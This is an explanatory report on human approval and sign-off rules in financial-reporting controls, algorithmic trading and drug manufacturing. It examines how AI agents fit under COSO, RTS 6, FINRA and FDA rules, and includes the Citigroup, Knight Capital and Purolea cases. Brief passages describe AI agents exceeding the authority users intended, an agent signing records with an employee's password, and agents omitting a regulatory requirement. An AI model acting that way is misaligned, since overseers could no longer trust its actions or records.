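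Software could reduce the work of some of this documentation. A log can record that the controller opened 31 invoices, compared two reports and rejected three payments. It can't record the controller's judgment unless the controller writes it down, and the companies found this kind of documentation most burdensome. If an agent drafts the explanation and the controller accepts it with a click, the auditor again has only a sign-off as evidence of that judgment.

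### Controls that run without a person

Many accounting controls involve no human decision. In a three-way match, the payment system compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivery, and blocks payment if they disagree. The program applies the same check to every invoice. AS 2201 therefore lets auditors use benchmarking for entirely automated controls. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline, and may rely on that result in later years without repeating the test.

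To rely on an earlier test, the auditor must verify that the control hasn't changed since the baseline. The company's general IT controls, which govern who can change programs, who has access to them and how the computers run, must also be effective, and the auditor has to keep testing those. If any programmer can edit the three-way match, last year's test is little evidence that it still works. The control may also depend on data that change while the program stays the same. For example, a match against a supplier list offers little protection if anyone can add a supplier. Even if these conditions are met, the auditor has to establish a new baseline after some time.

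The PCAOB says benchmarking suits purchased software that the vendor doesn't let customers modify. An agent built on a generative AI model is nearly the opposite, because its output can vary for the same invoice and its behavior can change when the vendor updates the model or an employee rewrites the instructions. A fixed limit written in ordinary code, such as a payment cap, can qualify for benchmarking even if the agent that proposes the payments can't.

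This gives companies a practical reason to replace weak human approvals with fixed rules where they can. An auditor usually needs new evidence each year that people are still checking payments, but can rely on an earlier test of a program that hasn't changed, as long as the IT controls remain effective.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The SEC requires managers to judge their controls against a recognized framework, and auditors must use the same one. Most companies use the framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which five accounting and auditing associations sponsor. On February 23, 2026, COSO published guidance on applying the framework to generative AI, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026). It covers AI agents as well as simpler tools that extract data or draft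 text.

The guidance treats an AI system's outputs as assertions that need evidence, which is a sensible starting point because these systems can sound fluent and confident when they are wrong. If an agent reports that invoice 20388 matches its delivery note, the company should verify the match, checking more thoroughly the more harm an error could do.

Emett and colleagues also advise companies to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its outputs, which applies the maker-checker principle to settings. Otherwise, one employee could lower the agent's standard for a match and then approve a false entry alone. Prompts and thresholds therefore need version histories and documented approval of changes, much like program code.

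Their test for reliance on AI is the most useful part for judging approval logs. Management relies on AI when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. The guidance illustrates the distinction with an AI system that matches journal entries, the individual records in a company's ledger, to their supporting documents:

- *Reliance.* The AI system matches the entries, and a manager approves the posting after looking only at its output.
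- *Non-reliance.* The AI system suggests matches, and the person responsible for the control performs the matching again, for all the items or a sample, and documents the review.

A human approves in both cases, but in the reliance case the approval doesn't reduce the company's dependence on the AI system, so the company needs evidence about the system itself. Emett and colleagues ask for a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, an explanation of how the company chose samples and resolved exceptions, and enough retained material to show that the control worked. Brandt's approval would be a case of reliance if Brandt saw only the agent's proposal. The company may need less evidence if the employee has redone the matching.

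A company that rechecks only a sample of an AI system's work still seems to rely on the system. Suppose the system matches 10,000 entries and gets 1% of them wrong. If an employee rechecks 50 entries at random, the sample has only about a 40% chance of containing any of the 100 errors, and the company still depends on the system for the other 9,950 entries. A large enough sample can support a conclusion about the error rate, but it doesn't check every entry.

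The guidance doesn't require a human decision for every entry. In one example, an agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically if its confidence in the match is above a validated threshold and the entry breaks no company policy. It sends all other entries to a person, with enough context to make a decision. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged record and a check of samples afterwards. The company also monitors the model for changes in behavior.

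The word "validated" matters in this example because a model that reports 98% confidence isn't necessarily right 98% of the time. The company would have to run the agent on entries whose correct matches it already knows and measure how often the agent is wrong above each possible threshold. People then authorize a system with tested limits and approve the exceptions one by one. This could be a stronger control than having a manager click through all 10,000 entries, provided that the company keeps the threshold it chose from the test. The guidance warns about "threshold creep", in which a company gradually lets more through without review.

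In another of its cases, a generative AI process used past invoices to estimate expenses whose bills hadn't arrived. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly expense. The accounting team found the gap when it compared actual and expected figures at month-end. An approval gate couldn't have caught this, because there was no entry to approve. The case is an illustration with no named company, so it shows how such an error can happen but not how often.

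AI agents can also affect who approves an action. In one internal audit example, an AI system assigned control testing to a junior employee because the data on staff expertise were wrong. The company added a second check for high-risk and Sarbanes-Oxley work. When a system picks the approvers, an auditor applying AS 2201 would need to examine how it picks them, because an approval is deficient if the approver lacks the necessary competence.

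COSO's text is guidance and carries a disclaimer that it provides general information only. It presents its reliance test as a "working definition". The Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI* lists the text's five authors, who include three academics and employees of Meta and the audit firm EY. Deloitte, another large audit firm, considers the publication most effective when companies treat it as building on COSO's 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook".

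In *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026), Deloitte recommends matching the amount of human review and approval to the risk of each use, with particular rigor where AI output could affect material amounts in the accounts. It suggests logging the approvals along with the model version, prompts, and main inputs and outputs. It also advises managers to agree early with their auditors on what will count as sufficient evidence. This is practical because auditors still have to apply AS 2201, which the PCAOB adopted in 2007 and which doesn't mention AI agents. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 leave the standard's tests of design, operation, authority and competence unchanged.

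## What do securities rules require people to approve in algorithmic trading?

In COSO's reconciliation example, people test and set a limit, and the software acts alone within it. Trading firms have worked this way for years, because an algorithm can send thousands of orders a minute, too many for anyone to read. EU and US securities rules therefore concentrate on who authorizes the algorithm, who sets its limits and who can stop it. They require a person to approve an individual order only in a few situations, for example when a firm wants to send an order that its own controls have blocked.

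### Authorizing the algorithm

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines parameters of an order, such as its price, size or timing, with "limited or no human intervention". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties. It has applied since January 2018 and binds trading firms directly. The UK kept it after leaving the EU and also has a Senior Managers Regime, which makes key employees personally accountable.

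Suppose a Paris brokerage builds an algorithm that splits clients' large share sales into small orders spread over the day. Under Article 5 of RTS 6, the firm must test whether the algorithm behaves in unintended ways and whether it keeps working in a stressed market. A person designated by senior management must then authorize its deployment. Article 8 also requires the firm, before deployment, to set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of exchanges it uses.

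The Paris firm might limit the algorithm to 40 French shares, two exchanges and orders of at most €200,000. If the algorithm sends 9,000 orders on its first day, the designated person has authorized the system, but nobody has approved the individual orders.

RTS 6 reserves several decisions for people:

| Decision | Who makes it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy an algorithm or update it substantially | A person designated by senior management | 5 |
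| Make a material change to the live trading environment | A designated person must review it first | 11 |
| Accept the yearly validation report | Senior management | 9 |
| Restart a strategy that has reached its limit on repeated executions | A designated staff member | 15(3) |
| Send an order that the firm's controls have blocked | A designated individual, with verification by risk management | 15(6) |

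Article 5 also requires firms to record every material software change, including when it was made, what it changed, who made it and who approved it. RTS 6 doesn't expressly require the approver to be a different person from the programmer. But its preamble calls for less dependence on any single person, and Article 1 requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, so a firm would struggle to defend letting programmers approve their own changes. Even a separate approver may share the programmer's assumptions, just as Citibank's three approvers shared assumptions about the Revlon payment.

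A substantial update to a trading algorithm needs a new authorization. Under ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), a modification is substantial if it may alter the algorithm's behavior, risk or compliance. The briefing describes it as good practice to consider retesting after a firm retrains a machine learning component or replaces an outside supplier. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If the vendor of an AI agent updates the underlying model every few weeks, a trading firm may need to test and authorize the agent again each time.

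Once a year, the firm's risk managers must review its algorithms, strategies and approval process and write a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. As part of the review, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The senior managers' approval resembles management's yearly assessment under Sarbanes-Oxley.

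### Whether the approvers understand the algorithm

RTS 6 is more specific about competence than most of the rules on payments. Article 3 requires a firm to have enough staff with technical knowledge of its algorithms, testing methods, trading strategies and legal duties. Risk and compliance staff must also have "sufficient authority to challenge" the people running the algorithms if trading becomes disorderly or looks abusive.

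Firms seem to find this hard. Culley's *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* (2023) draws on 2021 interviews with 19 practitioners, most of them senior staff at investment firms and three regulators. One senior compliance officer thought "very few people" outside the trading desk and the developers understood what each algorithm did, even in basic terms. Another said compliance staff mostly rely on what the programmer tells them, which makes them a poor independent check. A third interviewee had spent much of their career in algorithmic compliance without being able to read code.

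This isn't evidence that sign-offs often fail. The interviewees couldn't recall any incident caused by a failure of controls before deployment, and Culley found that most of their firms had done their best to comply. But Culley recruited them through a professional network, and people have reasons not to volunteer their own firm's accidents. Culley thought the greatest risks to the controls were fatigue, complacency, cost pressure, overreliance on outside knowledge and overly generous limits. Generous limits contributed to an accident at Citigroup's London trading firm the following year.

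### When a trader approves every order

According to ESMA, a firm can't avoid these duties by having a trader approve each order before it goes out. MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading mentions limited or no human intervention, but ESMA reasons that an algorithm has still determined the order's parameters. In its view, a firm is outside the definition only if people determine all of those parameters. Software that only routes orders to an exchange, confirms them or processes completed trades is also outside the definition.

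Suppose an AI agent recommends a company's shares, and a trader decides how many to buy, when and at what price, then enters the order. Under ESMA's reading, this isn't algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm carries out the order. If the agent instead fills in the order, including the quantity and price, and waits for the trader to click "approve", this is algorithmic trading, however carefully the trader checks the order. The firm then needs a designated person to authorize the agent, along with testing, preset limits and monitoring, and the trader's approval of the order doesn't replace any of these.

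ESMA's reading is open to challenge, since the briefing isn't binding and a court might decide that a trader who researches each proposal and often rewrites it provides more than "limited" intervention. But ESMA has a good practical argument. The rules exist because a badly chosen price or quantity can disrupt a market, and it does the same damage whether or not somebody approved it.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

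Article 15 of RTS 6 requires automatic controls between the algorithm and the market. They must stop orders priced outside set bounds, orders of unusually large value or volume, and excessive messages to an exchange. Another control switches a strategy off after a preset number of repeated executions, and the strategy stays off until a designated staff member switches it on again.

ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which warn the trader, who may override them. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. A block that the trader or the trading desk can override isn't a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. To keep traders from getting around a hard block by splitting an order, ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the whole order as well as to each piece.

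A soft block should take some effort to dismiss. ESMA suggests, for example, making the trader re-enter the order's parameters. Retyping is slower than a click and gives the trader another chance to notice an extra zero, though it doesn't prove that the trader thought about the order. ESMA also wants the staff who monitor trading to see the soft blocks and get an alert when there are several.

Firms should keep statistics on how often each control triggers. Recording how often traders override the warnings would also help. If traders override 99% of them, either the thresholds are too low or the traders have stopped reading the warnings.

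### Letting a blocked order through

A blocked order can be legitimate. A client might ask the Paris firm to sell €260,000 of shares in one order at the close, when the firm's limit is €200,000. Article 15(6) of RTS 6 lets the firm send such an order in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for that specific trade. Risk management has to verify the exception and a designated individual has to authorize it, so the trader can't send the order alone. This is the only provision in RTS 6 that requires a person to authorize a single order.

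ESMA's briefing sounds stricter. It says traders shouldn't be able to override a hard block on their own, or even with a third party's consent, without first having the limit thoroughly reviewed. Risk management and compliance should take part in any change to the limit. But the briefing also says firms should have written procedures for exceptions under Article 15(6).

The two positions are compatible if the firm, not the trader, grants the exception. A trader who gets a colleague's OK in a chat message has treated a hard block as a soft one. But the firm has used Article 15(6) as intended if a risk officer verifies the €260,000 order and a designated manager releases it, while the limit stays at €200,000 for all other orders.

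The remaining difference is that Article 15(6) doesn't require a review of the limit before each exception, while ESMA seems to want one. ESMA's guidance can't prohibit what a regulation permits, but a cautious firm could satisfy both by checking whether €200,000 is the right limit for this share, and recording the answer, before it releases the order.

### Monitoring and cancellation

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function to monitor algorithmic trading in real time for as long as the firm is sending orders. The risk function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and it doubts that an IT department has the power to challenge a trader.

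The monitoring software must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, but people only have to respond "in a timely manner". Article 12 requires the firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each. Cancellation can't undo completed trades, so a slow response can be expensive. One of Culley's interviewees said their firm had no kill switch "per se" because it didn't trade on its own account, which is a weak reason because Article 12 expressly covers clients' orders.

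### Citigroup's basket order: 711 warnings and two clicks

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, describes what happened next.

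The trader checked one figure, which should have been the value of the basket. Because a data feed was down, the software had multiplied the 58 million units by minus one instead of by the price. The trader saw minus 58 million, took it for the intended sale and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks produced 65 of the warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling through the list. A warning about the total value of the basket was at the bottom, but it gave no amount because of the missing data.

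A second window then displayed the total value of the orders that remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". These are the FCA's figures for each stage:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader's two clicks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
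| Suspended while the system was executing them | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

Within five minutes, a major European share index was down just over 4% from its previous close. At 9:07 the trader noticed an unexpected, fast-growing position on a risk screen, found the error and cancelled the orders at 9:10 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million.

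With the second click in London, the trader approved a total about 3,400 times the intended amount, even though it was on the screen. Showing the total about to leave the bank is therefore a less convincing remedy than it looked in the Revlon case. The regulators don't explain why the trader approved the order. The trader had already seen the expected number once and had just dismissed hundreds of warnings, so the last window may have seemed like a formality. Nobody else had to approve the order, which made the trader both maker and checker.

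The people monitoring the trades didn't catch the error either. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate the 284 alerts it received about large orders. Its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email about the incident at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

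PRA investigators found that Citigroup had known about some of these weaknesses. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a warning about what turned out to be a real problem, and said that faulty market data often triggered that warning. People who get frequent false alarms learn to dismiss warnings, an effect researchers call alert fatigue.

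Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup's business made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients, without the required approval from the responsible committee. They didn't know they needed it. Thirty-one of the changes raised the maximum. The system evidently accepted changes that the committee hadn't approved.

The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, after discounts for settling. They accepted that the trader's input error had started the incident, but they based the fines on the firm's controls. The trader's two approvals did not reduce the firm's responsibility. The FCA said a hard block on a basket's total value would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, while London had only a soft block, at $100 million. The FCA also described the warning window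 as "poorly designed".

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a hard block in London for baskets above $4 billion and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit is still about 70 times what the trader meant to sell. It wouldn't stop someone who entered $580 million instead of $58 million, so the firm still depends on its other limits, and on traders reading their warnings, to catch smaller mistakes.

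### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. These brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). A hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection therefore can't raise its own credit limit.

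The SEC rule applies equally to orders from traders and computers. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the views of its staff and aren't binding, a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person may rely on manual controls. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the broker needs automated controls, even if a person approved the order. EU law is less strict because the blocks in RTS 6 are mandatory only for algorithmic trading, although ESMA expects other firms to have some protection against mistaken orders.

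People do have to set the limits. The SEC expects brokers to choose each customer's credit limit after looking into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document the decision. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a broker that adjusts a limit should also document the reason and make sure that temporary changes are reversed. A temporary increase resembles the exception in Article 15(6) of RTS 6, which lets through one specific trade, but it is broader because any order can use the higher limit until the broker lowers it again.

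At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital: the missing second technician

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. That July it installed new software on a system that sent orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the system's eight servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once activated that code. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

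On August 1, the other seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending orders to fill them long after they were complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares, and it never retested the old code after the move. The firm made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

At about 1,500 a second, these trades were too fast for anyone to approve one by one. Knight needed someone to approve the installation. A second technician who compared the eight servers would probably have noticed that one didn't have the new code, but a reviewer who looked only at the code could have approved it without noticing. The reviewer has to check what is running on the servers, which software could also do by comparing them automatically.

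Human monitoring was too weak to make up for the missing check. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software linked the limit to the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. An alert within five seconds, as RTS 6 now requires in the EU, would have come after about 7,400 trades. A limit that stopped the orders automatically could have prevented much more of the loss.

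The SEC also found fault with the chief executive's certification for 2012. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the certification stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls and procedures complied. A firm can have such processes and still have controls that don't work. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant.

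### Discretionary orders and AI agents

US rules require approval of individual orders when a broker chooses investments for a customer. Under FINRA Rule 3260, the customer must first give named individuals written authority to trade at their discretion, and the firm must accept the account in writing. A designated supervisor must then approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the account frequently for excessive trading. The word "promptly" allows the supervisor to approve an order after the trade has happened.

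The rule has an exception for brokers who decide only when and at what price to carry out a customer's order for a fixed amount of a particular security. This exception seems to cover an algorithm that spreads such an order over the day.

Rule 3110 covers a firm's trading more broadly. A registered principal (a supervisor who has qualified with FINRA) must review the firm's transactions and document the review in writing. The principal doesn't have to examine every transaction in detail, because firms may concentrate on the riskier ones.

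An AI agent that picked shares for customers would not fit easily under Rule 3260. The customer must authorize an individual, and software is not an individual, so a broker would presumably have to remain responsible for exercising the discretion. The supervisor would still have to approve every order. If the agent made 300 trades a day, approving them at one minute each would take five hours. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so a firm would have trouble arguing that trades chosen by software didn't need approval.

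In its 2026 guidance, FINRA lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as a risk, along with agents that exceed the authority the user meant to give them and chains of reasoning too complicated to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop" and how to track and restrict what agents do. Ruppert adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may also lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

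FINRA lets firms decide where a person should step in and doesn't require human approval of every trade an agent proposes. A brokerage could therefore let an agent trade with the firm's own money without a person approving each order, if the firm supervises the agent and sends every order through the automated controls that Rule 15c3-5 requires. If those controls don't work, the firm is violating the rule even if a trader has approved every order.

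## What does the FDA require of signatures and reviews in drug manufacturing?

A drug factory has to collect signatures throughout production, on procedures, cleaning logs, batch records and laboratory results, whereas a brokerage can let software trade all day within limits that people have set. The FDA treats signing validly and reviewing adequately as separate duties. If employees sign every record with the right password but read none of them, the company can comply with the signature rules and still violate the rules on review.

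### What makes an electronic signature valid

The FDA's rules on electronic signatures are in *Part 11* (1997) of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. They apply to electronic records that another FDA rule requires a company to keep, and to those it submits to the agency. They therefore cover electronic batch records, which the manufacturing rules require, but usually not logs that a company keeps by choice.

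Part 11 defines an electronic signature as a symbol or series of symbols that an individual adopts as the legally binding equivalent of their handwritten signature. If the signature and the record meet the requirements, the FDA accepts the signature in place of ink. Suppose a reviewer at a tablet plant signs a batch record on a computer. These are the main conditions:

- *Name, time and meaning (11.50).* The record must show the reviewer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. All of this must also appear on printouts.
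- *Link to the record (11.70).* Nobody should be able to cut the signature out and attach it to another record by ordinary means.
- *One owner (11.100).* The signature belongs to one individual, and the company can't reassign it when that person leaves. The company must verify the person's identity before issuing the signature. It must also certify to the FDA, in a letter signed by hand, that it intends its electronic signatures to be binding.
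- *Two components (11.200).* Unless the signature uses biometrics, such as a fingerprint, it needs at least two components, for example a user ID and a password. Only its genuine owner may use it, and the company must make sure that misusing it would take at least two people working together.

When a record carries several signatures, the stated meaning of each lets an inspector distinguish the operator who wrote the record from the supervisor who reviewed it.

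Section 11.10 adds requirements for the computer system. The company must validate the system by testing that it works reliably and can detect altered records. The system must keep a time-stamped audit trail, and a correction can't hide the original entry. Authority checks must prevent people from signing records without permission. The company also needs written policies that hold employees responsible for anything they do under their signatures.

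The accountability policies are meant to deter falsification, and the controls as a whole should make it hard for signers to deny their signatures later. But Part 11 doesn't require evidence that the signer read the record, so a company that complied with Part 11 alone could identify who signed the record for a bad batch but might have no evidence that anyone had checked the batch.

### Signing thirty records in one session

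Part 11 relaxes the signature requirement for people who sign many records in one session. A reviewer with thirty batch records to sign must enter both a user ID and a password for the first signature. Each of the other 29 needs only one component, such as the password, that only the reviewer can use. If the reviewer logs out for lunch, the next signature needs both components again.

Just clicking "approve" doesn't seem to qualify, even in the middle of a session, because anyone sitting at the unlocked computer could do it. Under the shortcut, each signing is still a separate act with its own time and meaning, so thirty approvals take thirty signings. By contrast, engineers can give the coding agent CodeBuddy permission that lasts a whole session.

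Retyping a password doesn't force anyone to read, any more than retyping order details at a soft block does. If each signature takes six seconds, the reviewer could sign all thirty records in three minutes.

### Why an AI agent can't sign

Part 11 doesn't define "individual", but its requirements for electronic signatures only make sense for a human being. An AI agent has no handwritten signature for an electronic one to replace, and a company can't verify its identity as it would an employee's. Giving the agent a cryptographic key wouldn't help, because Part 11 treats a digital signature as a type of electronic signature, so it still requires an individual signer.

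If an employee stored their password in the agent and let it sign overnight, the agent would be using a signature that only its genuine owner may use. The employee might argue that they had authorized those signatures in advance, since Part 11's definition includes symbols that an individual has "authorized", but the agent would still be the one using the signature. The records would also be misleading, because they would show that the employee reviewed a batch at 3 a.m. when they were asleep.

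An agent can still prepare a record, check it for missing entries and send it to the right person. Giving the agent its own account is safest, because the audit trail then shows which entries came from software.

### The quality unit's duties

Section 211.22 of the FDA's manufacturing rules requires a quality unit with the responsibility and authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records for errors, and it approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It must put its own procedures in writing and follow them.

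These duties include two types of approval. When the unit reviews the record of a finished batch, it is approving a record, and a mistake affects one batch. Approving a master production record, the standing instructions for making a product, is closer to authorizing a system, because a wrong temperature in those instructions could spoil every batch until someone notices.

### Letting a machine do one person's job

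For some production steps, the FDA requires one person to do the work and another to check it:

| Step | First person | Second person | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring ingredients | Weighs or measures them | Checks the amount and the label, and that the quality unit released the ingredient | 211.101(c) |
| Adding ingredients | Adds each one to the batch | Verifies the addition | 211.101(d) |
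| Calculating yield | Calculates how much product the batch produced | Verifies the calculation independently | 211.103 |
| Cleaning and maintaining major equipment | Does the work and signs the log | Double-checks the work and signs the log | 211.182 |
| Other significant steps in a batch | Performs the step | Supervises it directly or checks it | 211.188(b)(11) |

Paragraph (c) of the eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, however, lets automated equipment take the first person's place in these steps if one person checks that it "properly performed the operation". When the FDA added the paragraph in 2008, it said in the Federal Register that it was clarifying a policy it had followed since 1978.

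Suppose an automatic scale weighs out 12 kilograms of lactose for each batch. One worker must check that the scale is doing this properly, but doesn't have to stand beside it every time. How often and how closely the worker must check depends on the equipment and its level of automation. The worker may be the machine's operator or somebody else, but needs suitable training. The FDA reworded its original proposal because some manufacturers thought it would require a person to repeat the machine's calculations by hand.

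The rest of section 211.68 requires the company to calibrate or inspect the equipment under a written program, check the data going in and coming out, and allow only authorized staff to change master production records. The amount of checking depends on how complex and reliable the system is, so an agent built on generative AI would presumably need more checking than a weighing scale.

Unlike the bank rules on maker-checker, the FDA's rules for these steps specify that software can be the maker but a person must be the checker.

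### Why the FDA kept a person as the checker

Some manufacturers argued to the FDA that a validated system with real-time alarms didn't need a human check. The FDA replied that a person must still verify that the system is operating as planned and watch for abnormalities. In 1995, it had pointed out that computers malfunction and said that no automated system could "completely substitute for human oversight and supervision".

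One company or group argued that validation was an independent check, and a more reliable one than having a person watch. The FDA agreed that validation was important but distinguished it from checking the equipment's actual performance. This distinction is sensible, because Knight Capital's old code had also once worked, and then the software around it changed.

Another commenter proposed using machines to check people's work. When a worker adds an ingredient, for example, a scanner could read the bar codes on the ingredient and the equipment to confirm that they belong together. The FDA conceded that such a system might be possible but declined to let it replace the second person who checks the work. It also refused to let automated equipment both perform a step and check it.

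The bar-code proposal was the strongest of these. A scanner doesn't get tired, so it would probably catch a wrong ingredient more reliably than a worker at the end of a night shift, though the FDA didn't compare their error rates. But a person may notice problems that nobody programmed the scanner to detect, such as a torn bag or powder of the wrong color. The rule allows a company to use both.

A separate FDA policy guide lets companies document an automated system's checks in the batch record to meet the requirement to identify who performed or checked a step. When one commenter read the guide as permission to automate the checking entirely, the FDA disagreed and said that all automated systems need some human oversight.

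Paragraph (c) does not cover laboratory checks. Under section 211.194, one person signs for performing a test and a second reviews the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. Commenters wanted the FDA to require only one person when an instrument runs the test. The FDA reasoned that someone still starts the instrument and checks that it is the right one and works properly. That employee counts as the person performing the test, so someone else must still review the records.

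Issuing a batch record isn't on the list either. It requires only one signed check, but the FDA insisted that a person make it even if a computer creates the record. The exception also doesn't cover the quality unit's duties under 211.22, so a company can't use it to let an agent approve specifications or release batches.

### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026, the FDA applied the quality unit's duties to documents produced by AI agents. It did so in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a maker of homeopathic drugs, including treatments for shingles and genital herpes.

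FDA investigators had inspected the plant the previous October. The company told them it was using AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records. According to the FDA, the company violated section 211.22(c) by failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the company released the drugs.

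The investigators found that the company had sold its drugs without first doing process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs of the required quality. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

An approval step might not have solved this problem. A reviewer who read every document the agents wrote could still have overlooked the missing validation, because no document mentioned it, as with the unrecorded supplier expense in COSO's guidance. To notice the gap, the reviewer had to know the rules from another source. The FDA told Purolea that it should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation if it resumed manufacturing, which would do more to address the company's lack of knowledge than an approval step could.

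The company had already stopped production. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. The FDA therefore allows an agent to draft a procedure if an authorized person reviews it before the company relies on it. The letter doesn't specify how long the review should take or what record would prove it happened.

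A warning letter notifies a company of the FDA's findings and gives it 15 working days to respond. If the company doesn't correct the problems, the FDA may take legal action, such as seeking to seize products or obtain an injunction. The letter shows how the FDA interprets 211.22(c) when software has written the documents. Other companies should expect inspectors to use the same interpretation, although the letter isn't a court judgment and doesn't create a new rule for them.

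The case is less helpful for predicting how the FDA would treat a well-run company whose reviewers sign too quickly. Purolea's violations were severe. Investigators found insects and filth in the plant, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes. The FDA objected to missing reviews, so it didn't have to decide how thorough a review must be.

### The EU's Qualified Person

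US rules assign the final decision on a batch to a quality unit. EU rules assign it to a Qualified Person, an individual who must meet legal standards of education and experience. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a Qualified Person must certify each batch before the manufacturer can sell it, and must have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for.

The Qualified Person must personally ensure that the manufacturer's license permits the certification, that the batch complies with any additional national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. Annex 16 lists 21 further points that they may delegate to trained staff or outside parties, such as confirming that the records are complete, that test results meet the specification, and that any investigations have gone far enough. The Qualified Person remains responsible for these points and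 needs continuing assurance that the manufacturer's quality system is reliable.

Like a chief financial officer who signs a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, a Qualified Person relies heavily on other people's work. However, a Qualified Person certifies individual batches and can hold one back. Naming one person makes responsibility clear, but if that person rarely checks the work they delegate, the certificate can become a formality.

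The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), on computer systems, prevents software from certifying a batch's release. The system must allow only Qualified Persons to do this, and they should use an electronic signature that identifies them. Its general requirements for electronic signatures are shorter than the FDA's. A signature must have the same effect as a handwritten one within the company, be permanently linked to its record, and include the date and time.

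The EU's Annex 11 guidance allows either a second operator or "validated electronic means" to check critical data that someone has typed in by hand. By contrast, the FDA in 2008 refused to let a machine replace the second person in production steps such as adding ingredients.

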